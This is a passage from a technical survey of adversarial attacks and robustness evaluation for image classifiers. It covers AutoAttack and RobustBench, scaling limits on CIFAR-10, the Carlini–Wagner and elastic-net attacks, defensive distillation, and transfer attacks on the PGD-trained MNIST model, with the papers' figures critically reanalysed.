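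A robust accuracy thus applies to one radius and may poorly predict accuracy at another. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting the whole curve of accuracy against radius. It computes the curve using minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change to each image that causes an error. If the smallest changes found for four images are 0.10, 0.25, 0.32 and 0.40, robust accuracy is 75% at a radius of 0.20, 50% at 0.30 and 25% at 0.35. These curves are upper bounds too, because the attacks may miss a smaller change that causes an error.

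### AutoAttack

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for testing defences. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it, evaluators should adapt their attacks to the defence, use several different kinds and verify that each has converged. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the checklist could overestimate robustness. They blamed the lack of a test that works without tuning for each new defence, and they built AutoAttack to provide one. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the previous ones failed to fool:

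1. Auto-PGD (APGD) on the cross-entropy loss.
2. APGD on a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed at each of nine wrong classes.
3. FAB, a gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, also aimed at nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's output scores but no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries.

The first three attacks take 100 steps per run.

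APGD adjusts its step size according to its progress. It starts at 2ε, the full width of the ball, so that early steps can explore widely. With a budget of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, the algorithm halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since.

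At a radius of 8/255, APGD starts with a step size of 16/255. If only 12 of the first 22 steps raise the loss, it halves the step size to 8/255. After each halving, the search restarts from the altered image with the highest loss so far. If 17 of the next 19 steps then raise the loss, the step size stays at 8/255. Each step also repeats a quarter of the previous movement, which keeps the search from changing direction too abruptly. Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD using the same kind of momentum on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues. APGD reached a higher loss than PGD did with any of the seven fixed step sizes they tested.

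The second loss addresses a numerical problem. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 10 changes none of its predicted labels, but it can stop an attack on cross-entropy. Take three logits, 5 for the correct class and 3 and 1 for the others. The correct class has a probability of about 0.87, which leaves a usable gradient. After multiplication, the logits are 50, 30 and 10, and the probability is so close to 1 that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1 exactly. The gradient then becomes zero. The DLR loss avoids this by dividing one gap between logits by another:

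(highest wrong logit − correct logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

The DLR loss is −0.5 both before and after the multiplication, and it becomes positive only when the network misclassifies the image. This can greatly affect the measured robustness. One CIFAR-10 network in the comparison classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly and 79.67% under APGD on cross-entropy, so it looked almost immune. Its accuracy fell to 41.16% under APGD on the DLR loss.

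Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks with deterministic predictions. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one of them, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. No single attack was reliable on every network. For one CIFAR-10 defence with a published accuracy of 52.4%, FAB found no errors beyond those on unaltered images. The two versions of APGD reduced accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, Square Attack to 20.44%, and all four attacks together to 18.50%.

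### How far the first-order conjecture holds

AutoAttack also tests the conjecture by Mądry and colleagues that robustness to PGD extends to every first-order (gradient-based) attack. Croce and Hein ran it on the released versions of both networks, whose earlier published figures differ slightly from those in the tables above.

| Accuracy | MNIST, radius 0.3 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
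| On unaltered images | 98.53% | 87.14% |
| Previously published, under attack | 89.62% | 47.04% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 90.57% | 44.75% |
| APGD, DLR | 90.57% | 44.28% |
| FAB | 93.69% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 88.56% | 53.10% |
| All four together | 88.50% | 44.04% |

The conjecture holds up well for CIFAR-10. Three gradient-based attacks with different losses and search strategies produce accuracies within half a point of each other, and the strongest reduces accuracy to 2.76 points below the published figure. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, still lists 44.04% as the lowest accuracy anyone has established for this network.

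Square Attack uses less information than the three gradient-based attacks, but it found the most errors on eight of the nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, and tied for the most on the ninth. This does not contradict the conjecture, which covers only attacks that follow gradients. It does go against Mądry and colleagues' argument that their guarantee would be even stronger against attackers who can only evaluate the network and not compute its gradients. Researchers usually suspect gradient masking in such cases.

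The conjecture also concerns only how high an attack can push a given loss, and the choice of loss matters more than the search method. Across 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD when both maximised cross-entropy. With the DLR loss, the averages were 50.47% and 48.53%. Switching from PGD to APGD therefore lowered accuracy by one or two points, while switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it by about four to five and a half.

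The conjecture is also limited to attackers who stay inside the perturbation set S, here the ℓ∞ ball, because all the restarts behind it took place there. If a gradient-based attack that measures its changes in another norm succeeds with changes outside S, that does not refute the conjecture, which does not cover such attacks. The min-max formula likewise supports a guarantee only against adversaries confined to S, although the 2017 paper's abstract suggests a broader one with the phrase "a concrete security guarantee that would protect against any adversary". The paper's evidence that the MNIST network also resists ℓ2 changes comes from a separate experiment, not from the formula.

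### RobustBench and its ranking

Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench to compare networks under identical conditions. Its ℓ∞ leaderboards fix the radius at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. It also has ℓ2 leaderboards but none for sparse changes, although ℓ1-AutoAttack can now test those. The organisers run AutoAttack on every submission themselves. They use attacks instead of certificates because certified bounds are often far too low for networks not trained for certification.

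The leaderboard excludes networks that have zero gradients, make randomised predictions or solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. These designs often defeat standard attacks without adding much robustness, and testing them properly requires an attack written for the particular defence. The rule makes the ranking more trustworthy but less comprehensive.

Outside researchers may submit stronger attacks. RobustBench therefore lists two figures, the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy, which is the lowest that any accepted evaluation has produced. The ranking follows the best known figure. In two cases this made a large difference:

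- MeanSparse adds an operation to a network after training to suppress small variations in its internal features. Added to the top-ranked CIFAR-10 network, it appeared to raise accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that replaced the new operation with a smoother one when computing gradients reduced this to 73.10%, below the original network.
- Another defence adds a block based on differential equations to an existing robust network. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Transfer examples from the underlying network brought the figure down to 64.20%.

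On the leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, RobustBench records the same correction for MeanSparse, from 44.78% to 42.25%, so the network lost first place. AutoAttack is best treated as a minimum test, as Croce and Hein also describe it.

Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack does not show how close it has come to the worst case, so a high score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack. They built ensembles of minimum-norm attacks and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Judged over a range of radii, their ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of the 13 under ℓ∞. AutoAttack stayed ahead on at least three, which is a good argument for running both. Rankings also depended on the radius. When they moved it away from the leaderboard's value, all ten ImageNet networks they ranked under ℓ∞ shifted by at least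 two places.

### Current results and the remaining gap

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by almost 30 percentage points since the original PGD-trained network. Much of the rise came with larger networks and more training images, as these four RobustBench entries show. The first number in each network's name is its depth in layers, and the second is how many times wider it is than a basic version.

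| Year | Network | Synthetic training images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-106-16 | 1 million | 88.50% | 64.58% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 network ranks first. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it with the TRADES loss and a 10-step attack (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). It has roughly 365 million parameters, judging from the 267 and 316 million in shallower networks of the same width. Training used 500 million samples, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. Attacks within 8/255 still lower its accuracy by 20 percentage points.

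In 2020, Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 27.6% on ImageNet for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at a radius of 4/255, compared with the published 33.38%. The network classified 63.4% of unaltered images correctly. Researchers have since moved to much larger networks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) cites Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L as examples of networks that achieved strong results through scaling up.

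To find out whether scale alone could close the gap on CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted formulas to the results. For synthetic images as good as real ones, one of these formulas is:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training samples, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains as the minimum loss, which corresponds to a maximum accuracy of about 90%.

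The formula also shows how to divide a computing budget between network size and data. The two should grow at nearly the same rate, so a budget 100 times larger is best used on a network about 9 times larger and about 11 times as much data. The previous record holder was too large for its budget. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59%, while the older network, with 267 million, reached 70.69%.

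These savings are small compared with the computation still needed to match human performance. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for their best network. The estimate is imprecise because it extrapolates so far from one dataset and one family of networks. Even so, it suggests that scaling up present methods is unlikely to close the gap by itself.

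For the human benchmark, three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had misclassified. Assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The attack targeted the network, so this figure does not measure how well people would withstand an attack designed for them.

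Some of the altered images no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of them invalid, using the three people's answers and those of GPT-4, a language model that can interpret pictures. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, so the attack had in effect changed the object shown. Changes of 0.4 on MNIST had caused the same problem, and it also arises on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a radius researchers chose assuming that labels would stay the same.

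Invalid images make 100% accuracy unattainable, but they don't explain why networks do worse than people. Removing them raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%, which leaves the gap at about 17 percentage points.

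## How the elastic-net attack works

The elastic-net attack searches for the smallest change to an input that produces a chosen outcome, usually one particular wrong label. PGD instead searches for the highest loss within a fixed radius. The elastic-net attack has no such limit, so it can change a single pixel by as much as the pixel's range allows. It extends an ℓ2 attack by Carlini and Wagner and uses the same loss.

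### The Carlini–Wagner attack

The aim is to find the smallest change δ that makes the network assign a target label t to the image x + δ. A label gives no gradient to follow, so Carlini and Wagner replace this condition with a function f that is zero or negative only when the attack has succeeded. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

They tried seven versions of f and found a gap between logits the most effective:

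f(x + δ) = max(highest logit of any other class − logit of t, −κ)

If the target's logit is 2 and the highest of the others is 5, f is 3. The parameter κ, called the confidence, sets the margin by which the target's logit must exceed the others before f stops falling. With κ = 0, f stops falling once the target's logit equals the highest of the others, so the attack ends at the decision boundary. With κ = 10, f keeps falling until the target's logit is 10 higher. This requires a larger change to the input, but the resulting example is more likely to fool other networks too.

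Cross-entropy, the usual loss in earlier attacks, performed worst. Its gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A constant c large enough to start the search is therefore about 500,000 times too large by the end, when the size of the change has little effect on the optimisation. The target class's logit changes almost linearly between the two images, so a single value of c can work throughout with a loss based on logits.

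The best c is usually the smallest one for which the attack succeeds. On MNIST, the attack rarely worked with c below 0.1 and always worked with c above 1, but these larger values changed the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found c by binary search, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure. They ran 20 rounds, each with 10,000 steps of Adam, an optimiser that uses momentum and adapts its step sizes.

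Carlini and Wagner keep pixels valid by replacing each one with ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimising w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. They also considered clipping each pixel after every step or clipping inside the loss. The first can disrupt an optimiser with momentum, because it changes the point from which the next step starts. The second can leave a pixel stuck beyond its limit, where its gradient is zero.

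### The elastic-net objective

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, add an ℓ1 term. Their attack minimises

c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

The attack is named after elastic-net regression, which penalises coefficients with the same mixture of ℓ1 and squared ℓ2 terms. Setting β to 0 gives the Carlini–Wagner objective.

The two penalties affect small changes differently. Reducing a pixel's change from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the squared ℓ2 term by 0.0003, but reducing it from 0.01 to 0 lowers the term by only 0.0001, so the attack gains less from each further reduction as the change nears zero. The ℓ1 term falls by 0.01β in both cases, so its incentive to reduce the change stays constant until the pixel is back at its original value.

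### One iteration

The attack uses an algorithm that Beck and Teboulle (2009) developed for tasks such as sharpening blurred images. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of c · f + ‖δ‖₂², leaving out the ℓ1 term, and move the image against it by a step size α.
2. Compare each pixel with its original value. If they differ by β or less, restore the original value. Otherwise, move the pixel back towards its original value by β.
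3. Clip any pixel below 0 or above 1 to that limit.
4. Add momentum: take the difference between the new image and the previous one, multiply it by k/(k + 3), where k counts iterations from zero, and start the next gradient step that much further on.

Suppose a pixel was originally 0.20 and β is 0.01. If the gradient step gives 0.205, the pixel returns to 0.20. A value of 0.50 becomes 0.49, and 1.30 becomes 1.29 and is then clipped to 1. If the pixel moved from 0.40 to 0.49 in iteration k = 9, momentum adds three quarters of that movement, and the next gradient step starts from 0.5575.

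Shrinkage happens in every iteration, so a pixel stays changed only if the gradient keeps pushing it away from its original value. With the step size and β both set to 0.01, an unaltered pixel starts to change only if its gradient is larger than 1.

Chen and colleagues run 1,000 iterations for each of nine values of c, starting from c = 0.001. The step size starts at 0.01 and falls during each run. One adversarial example therefore requires 9,000 gradient computations, which makes the attack slow compared with later ℓ1 attacks.

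### The size of the threshold

In the textbook algorithm, the shrinkage threshold is the step size α times the ℓ1 weight β, as shown by Beck and Teboulle and in lecture notes by Davenport, Egerstedt and Romberg (2021). With α and β both at 0.01, the threshold would be 0.0001, but Chen and colleagues use 0.01. Their supplementary proof omits α from the shrinkage step, then combines that step with a gradient step that includes α. The AdverTorch library, in a copy hosted by Gemfury, also subtracts β rather than αβ.

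This makes the attack behave as if the ℓ1 weight were β/α, which is 100β at the initial step size and grows as the step size falls. Once the iterations settle, the gradient step moves a changed pixel away from its original value by α times its gradient, and shrinkage moves it back by β. The two cancel when the gradient equals β/α, whereas at the minimum of the written objective the gradient would equal β.

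The adversarial examples are still valid, since the attack keeps only images that the network assigns to the target class. But β does not act as the weight shown in the formula, and an implementation with the textbook threshold would need a much larger β to produce similar results.

Beck and Teboulle's guarantees do not apply to this attack either. They prove that, after k iterations, the gap between the function's value and its minimum shrinks at least as fast as 1/k without momentum and 1/k² with their form of momentum. Both results require a convex function, one with a single valley. A deep network's loss is not convex, so the attack can settle on a larger change to the input than necessary.

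### Why the tanh substitution fails

Chen and colleagues first tried to minimise the new objective with the tanh substitution and Adam. They tested on an undefended MNIST network, using 1,000 correctly classified images and a random wrong label as the target for each. Both methods succeeded every time, and the table gives the average size of the changes to the images.

| β | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 with tanh |
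|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.63 | 1.953 | 0.512 | 22.46 |
| 0.00001 | 22.60 | 1.980 | 0.515 | 22.66 |
| 0.0001 | 20.98 | 1.951 | 0.521 | 23.11 |
| 0.001 | 17.40 | 2.001 | 0.594 | 22.42 |
| 0.01 | 13.56 | 2.395 | 0.852 | 22.27 |

With shrinkage, raising β from 0 to 0.01 makes the attack change fewer pixels by larger amounts, which reduces the ℓ1 size of the perturbation by 40% and increases its ℓ∞ size by two thirds. With tanh, β has almost no effect.

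Chen and colleagues attribute the difficulty with ordinary gradient descent to the kink in the ℓ1 term, whose slope jumps from −β to β at zero. In an ordinary gradient step, the term pushes with constant strength, so a pixel near its original value tends to jump back and forth across that value without landing on it. Shrinkage sets the change to exactly zero, but it cannot be combined with the tanh substitution, because the ℓ1 term is then no longer a simple sum of absolute values of the variables.

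The different thresholds probably matter too. At β = 0.01, the tanh results have an average ℓ1 size of 22.27 and an average ℓ2 size of 2.026. With these averages, the penalty as written is about 0.22 + 4.10 = 4.33, and the ℓ1 term contributes only 5% of it. The same calculation for shrinkage gives 0.14 + 5.74 = 5.87. The tanh version therefore does better on the objective as written, where β is too small for the ℓ1 term to matter much. If the ℓ1 weight is 1, the value that β/α implies at the start, shrinkage does better, with about 19.3 against 26.4 for tanh. A fair test of tanh would have to use this larger weight.

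### Choosing the final example

A run of the attack may produce many images that fool the network. Chen and colleagues use two rules to choose among them. The elastic-net (EN) rule picks the image with the lowest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², and the ℓ1 rule picks the one with the lowest ‖δ‖₁.

Suppose the attack finds two successful changes at its default β of 0.001. The first has an ℓ1 size of 17.4 and an ℓ2 size of 2.0, and the second has an ℓ1 size of 14.1 and an ℓ2 size of 2.2. The EN rule picks the first, which scores about 4.02 compared with about 4.85 for the second, while the ℓ1 rule picks the second. Nearly all of each EN score comes from the squared ℓ2 term, so at this β the EN rule is close to choosing by ℓ2 size alone, although the iterations that produced the candidates favoured sparse changes.

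More shrinkage does not always make the perturbation smaller. On CIFAR-10, under the ℓ1 rule, the average ℓ1 size of the perturbation fell to 5.15 at β = 0.005 but rose to 6.57 at β = 0.05, which Chen and colleagues attribute to excessive shrinking.

### Comparison with other attacks

Chen and colleagues compared their attack with the Carlini–Wagner attack and with iterative versions of FGSM, which take ten steps towards the target label. For each image, they used about 10,000 gradients to find the smallest budget at which the iterative attacks succeeded. They attacked undefended networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with β = 0.001 and random wrong labels as targets. In their table of results, every attack always succeeded except the iterative ℓ1 attack on ImageNet, which succeeded 77% of the time.

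| Attack | MNIST ℓ1 | MNIST ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 ℓ1 | CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ | ImageNet ℓ1 | ImageNet ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 22.46 | 0.514 | 13.62 | 0.044 | 232.2 | 0.030 |
| Iterative, ℓ1 | 32.94 | 0.591 | 17.53 | 0.055 | 526.4 | 0.054 |
| Iterative, ℓ∞ | 71.39 | 0.227 | 33.30 | 0.018 | 864.2 | 0.010 |
| Elastic-net, EN rule | 17.40 | 0.594 | 8.18 | 0.097 | 69.5 | 0.238 |
| Elastic-net, ℓ1 rule | 14.11 | 0.768 | 6.07 | 0.170 | 40.9 | 0.293 |

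Chen and colleagues emphasise that the EN rule finds changes with a smaller ℓ1 size than the iterative ℓ1 attack does, by 47% on MNIST, 53% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on ImageNet. The iterative ℓ1 attack is a weak baseline because it moves along the whole gradient and uses the ℓ1 norm only to set the step length. This spreads the change over many pixels instead of concentrating it on the most influential ones. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the iterative ℓ2 attack even found changes with a slightly smaller ℓ1 size than the ℓ1 version did.

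The Carlini–Wagner attack is a stronger baseline. Compared with it, the EN rule reduces the ℓ1 size by 23%, 40% and 70% on the three datasets. The ℓ2 size rises only slightly on MNIST, from 1.972 to 2.001, but more than doubles on ImageNet, from 0.705 to 1.563.

Chen and colleagues do not report how many pixels each attack changes, but the ℓ1 and ℓ2 sizes of the changes set a minimum. If an attack changes n values, the ℓ1 size is at most √n times the ℓ2 size, so n is at least (ℓ1/ℓ2)². On MNIST, the average sizes give a rough minimum of 130 pixels for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 41 for the elastic-net attack with the ℓ1 rule. On CIFAR-10, the minimum is about 1,200 of the 3,072 colour values for the Carlini–Wagner attack and about 100 for the elastic-net attack.

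Carlini and Wagner had already built a sparser attack, which Chen and colleagues left out of their comparison. It runs the ℓ2 attack, finds the pixel that contributes least to the result, forbids any change to it, and repeats until the attack fails. On an undefended MNIST network, it had to change an average of 16 pixels. Since no pixel can change by more than 1, the average ℓ1 size of its changes is at most 16, close to the elastic-net attack's 14.11. The elastic-net attack is useful for finding small ℓ1 changes, but these results do not show that it finds the smallest.

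Nearly all these results lie outside the perturbation sets used in PGD training. The average ℓ∞ size under the ℓ1 rule is 0.768 on MNIST, where the training radius is 0.3, and 0.170 on CIFAR-10, where the radius is about 0.031. The Carlini–Wagner averages also exceed both radii, though by much less on CIFAR-10.

The attack remains in common use. IBM's *EAD* repository, which holds the original code, has been read-only since July 2024, but the libraries Foolbox and Torchattacks include the attack. Foolbox uses the EN rule. The Torchattacks version with the EN rule runs 100 iterations per value of c by default, a tenth of the original number, so its default results may understate the attack's strength.

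### Distilled networks

Defensive distillation was a prominent defence when both attacks appeared. It trains a first network with a softmax that divides the logits by a temperature T, often 100, and records the probabilities this network assigns to each training image. A second network of the same design learns to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature, then classifies new images with T set to 1. The defence appeared to reduce the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

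The second network appeared protected because its logits were so large. Training divides the logits by 100, and the network learns much larger ones to compensate. Carlini and Wagner found that their absolute values summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. With logits this large, the gradient of the cross-entropy at T = 1 usually rounds to zero, a numerical failure that the DLR loss avoids.

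Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, scaled the logits back down and made two other small changes to an existing attack. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images while changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels. Their later attack uses the logits directly and succeeded on every image. Distillation made this attack somewhat harder, raising the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. FGSM still failed after they rescaled the logits, and they could not explain why.

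The elastic-net attack also succeeded every time with a randomly chosen target label, at all eleven temperatures Chen and colleagues tried between 1 and 100. With the EN rule, the average ℓ1 size rose from 17.75 at T = 1 to 22.74 at T = 100 on MNIST, and from 7.47 to 15.02 on CIFAR-10.

The two attacks differ more when the attacker has no access to the distilled network. Chen and colleagues computed adversarial examples on an undefended MNIST network and tried them on a distilled one with T = 100. The table shows how often the distilled network gave these examples the target label.

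| Confidence κ | Carlini–Wagner | Elastic-net, EN rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 44.4% | 37.0% |
| 30 | 78.1% | 76.3% |
| 40 | 87.4% | 95.2% |
| 50 | 80.6% | 98.6% |
| 60 | 67.9% | 90.0% |

Examples that only just cross the first network's boundary almost never transfer. The elastic-net attack transfers better than the Carlini–Wagner attack only from about κ = 35. At κ = 40, its successful examples have smaller perturbations than those of the Carlini–Wagner attack in both ℓ1 (52.33 against 61.25) and ℓ2 (4.81 against 4.98), so its advantage does not come from larger changes in either norm. Success falls again at very high κ, perhaps because the optimiser often cannot reach the required margin.

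Chen and colleagues suggest that shrinkage makes the examples more robust by removing small changes, but they did not test this separately. At κ = 50, the changes in successful elastic-net examples are large, averaging 66.22 in ℓ1 size and 0.978 in ℓ∞ size, so at least one pixel typically goes almost from black to white or the reverse. Sharma and Chen later tried the same approach on the PGD-trained MNIST network.

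### Retraining on elastic-net examples

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn to resist the attack. They took 1,000 MNIST training images and ran each attack towards all nine wrong labels, which gave 9,000 adversarial examples per attack. They added these to the training set with the correct labels, retrained the network and attacked it again. The elastic-net attack used the ℓ1 rule. The table shows the average size of the changes each attack then needed.

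| Added examples | Carlini–Wagner, ℓ1 | Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | Elastic-net, ℓ1 | Elastic-net, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.46 | 1.972 | 14.11 | 2.211 |
| Elastic-net | 26.11 | 2.468 | 17.04 | 2.653 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 24.97 | 2.470 | 15.49 | 2.628 |
| Both | 27.32 | 2.513 | 16.83 | 2.660 |

Both attacks still succeeded on every image when the target label was random, and on at least 99.7% of images when it was the hardest label. The retrained networks kept at least 99% accuracy on unaltered images. After training on elastic-net examples, the elastic-net attack needed changes with a 21% larger ℓ1 size, compared with 10% larger after training on Carlini–Wagner examples. Training on sparse changes helped more against sparse changes, but each kind of example gave some protection against the other attack.

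Chen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of adversarial example complement each other, but the evidence is thin. After training on both kinds, the elastic-net attack needed a slightly smaller ℓ1 change than after training on elastic-net examples alone, and almost the same ℓ2 change. The gains against the Carlini–Wagner attack were 5% in ℓ1 and 2% in ℓ2, and some of this may come from having more adversarial examples.

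Chen and colleagues computed the examples once, on the original network, so the retrained network only had to classify those fixed images correctly. PGD training makes new examples at every update. Making them with the elastic-net attack at its full settings would take 9,000 gradients per image at each update, compared with 40 for the MNIST recipe.

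## Elastic-net examples against the PGD-trained MNIST model

### The challenge and its 0.3 limit

In June 2017, Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to attack their MNIST network in a public competition, the *MNIST challenge*. They published the network's design and training code but kept its weights secret, so entrants had to compute adversarial examples on other networks and rely on them transferring to this one. Each entry contained altered versions of all 10,000 test images, and no pixel could change by more than 0.3, the radius used in training. The organisers ran each entry through the network and ranked the attacks by how far they lowered its accuracy.

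| Transfer attack, limit 0.3 | Accuracy of the secret network |
|---|---|
| AdvGAN, which trains a second network to generate the changes | 92.76% |
| PGD on three other PGD-trained copies | 93.54% |
| FGSM on an ordinarily trained network, using the gap between logits | 96.08% |
| PGD on an ordinarily trained network | 96.81% |

The organisers released the weights in October 2017 and accepted white-box attacks until May 2022. Their own PGD attack, with 50 random starts, reduced the model's accuracy to 89.62%. The strongest later entry, from August 2021, reduced it to 88.00%. Several years of open competition therefore lowered accuracy by less than two points among attacks that kept to the perturbation limit.

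### Transfer with the limit lifted

Sharma and Chen argued that the limit handicaps attacks designed for other norms and "imposes an unrealistic constraint on the attacker", and they attacked the same model without it.

They trained undefended networks of the same design as the target. From 1,000 random test images, they computed adversarial examples on either one of these networks or three at once, since an example that fools three networks is more likely to fool a fourth. They then tried the examples on the PGD-trained model. They never used the target's gradients, so anyone who knew the network's design and had the training data could have carried out the attack.

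The comparison covers the elastic-net attack with β = 0.01, the Carlini–Wagner attack, PGD, and PGD without a random start, which is called the iterative fast gradient method (I-FGM) in the paper. The confidence κ was varied for the first two attacks. The other two were run at radii from 0.1 to 1.0, and the reported radius is the smallest that gave the highest success rate. Targeted attacks aimed at a random wrong label. The table shows the results with three source networks, with sizes averaged over successful examples.

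| Attack | κ | Targeted success | ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | Untargeted success | ℓ1 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | – | 68.5% | 188.3 | 0.60 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 0.80 |
| I-FGM | – | 75.1% | 144.5 | 0.92 | 99.8% | 199.4 | 0.90 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 10 | 1.1% | 34.2 | 0.55 | 4.9% | 23.2 | 0.42 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 30 | 69.4% | 68.1 | 0.87 | 71.3% | 51.0 | 0.76 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 50 | 92.9% | 117.5 | 0.99 | 99.1% | 78.7 | 0.94 |
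| Carlini–Wagner | 70 | 34.8% | 169.7 | 0.99 | 99.0% | 119.4 | 0.99 |
| Elastic-net | 10 | 27.4% | 25.8 | 0.88 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 0.80 |
| Elastic-net | 30 | 85.8% | 49.6 | 1.00 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 0.97 |
| Elastic-net | 50 | 98.5% | 93.5 | 1.00 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 1.00 |
| Elastic-net | 70 | 67.2% | 148.9 | 1.00 | 99.8% | 90.8 | 1.00 |

The elastic-net attack has the highest targeted success rate, 98.5% at κ = 50. In the untargeted case, all four attacks exceed 99% at some setting, and they differ mainly in how much they change the image. At κ = 50, the elastic-net attack nearly matches PGD's success rate with a perturbation about a fifth as large in ℓ1 norm.

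Using three source networks instead of one raises the attack's success rate, partly because the perturbations are larger. At κ = 50, targeted success rises from 67.2% with one network to 98.5% with three, while the average ℓ1 size of the perturbation rises from 59 to 93. The single-network attack at κ = 70 is a fairer comparison, with an average ℓ1 size of 91 and a success rate of 82.7%. At roughly equal perturbation size, the extra networks add about 16 percentage points.

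Targeted success falls at κ = 70 with three networks but keeps rising up to that setting with one, probably because it is hard to find a change that satisfies such a large margin on three networks at once.

### Sparsity and distance from the ball

Nearly all of these examples break the rules of the challenge. Their average ℓ∞ sizes in the table range from 0.42 to 1.00, while PGD training aims to guarantee robustness to changes of up to 0.3. The experiment therefore does not contradict that guarantee, nor does it establish how much of the attack's success comes from sparsity and how much from larger changes to individual pixels.

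The Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no ℓ1 penalty, transfers almost as well at high confidence. At κ = 50, the elastic-net attack beats it by 5.6 points in the targeted case and by half a point in the untargeted case. An attack can therefore defeat this model without favouring sparse changes, provided its perturbations can exceed the ℓ∞ bound used in training.

The results with a single source network and κ = 10 support this. In some of these settings, the average ℓ∞ size of the changes is below 0.3.

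| β | Untargeted success | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Carlini–Wagner) | 1.8% | 12.57 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.0001 | 2.0% | 12.68 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| 0.001 | 2.5% | 11.79 | 1.04 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 11.8% | 10.91 | 1.86 | 0.73 |

The model misclassifies about 1.5% of unaltered test images, and Sharma and Chen do not mention excluding them. The first three success rates may therefore consist largely of mistakes the model would have made anyway. Success rises clearly only in the last row, where the average ℓ∞ size is more than twice the training radius, although the ℓ1 size is the smallest of the four. This pattern would be expected of a model that is robust inside the ℓ∞ training ball and weak outside it.

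Sparsity does help when the total change is modest. With three source networks and κ = 30, the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack succeeds on 71.3% of images, and its changes have an average ℓ2 size of 3.70. Setting β to 0.001 raises the success rate to 83.5% at almost the same ℓ2 size and lowers the ℓ1 size from 51 to 43. But it also raises the ℓ∞ size from 0.76 to 0.87, since concentrating a fixed amount of change must move some pixels further, so even this comparison does not separate the two explanations.

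ℓ∞ size alone also does not predict success. In the untargeted case, elastic-net examples at κ = 10 and Carlini–Wagner examples at κ = 30 have similar ℓ∞ sizes (0.80 and 0.76), but the elastic-net examples succeed on 39.9% of images and the Carlini–Wagner examples on 71.3%. The Carlini–Wagner examples contain more than twice as much total change.

### The case against ℓ∞ as a measure of visible change

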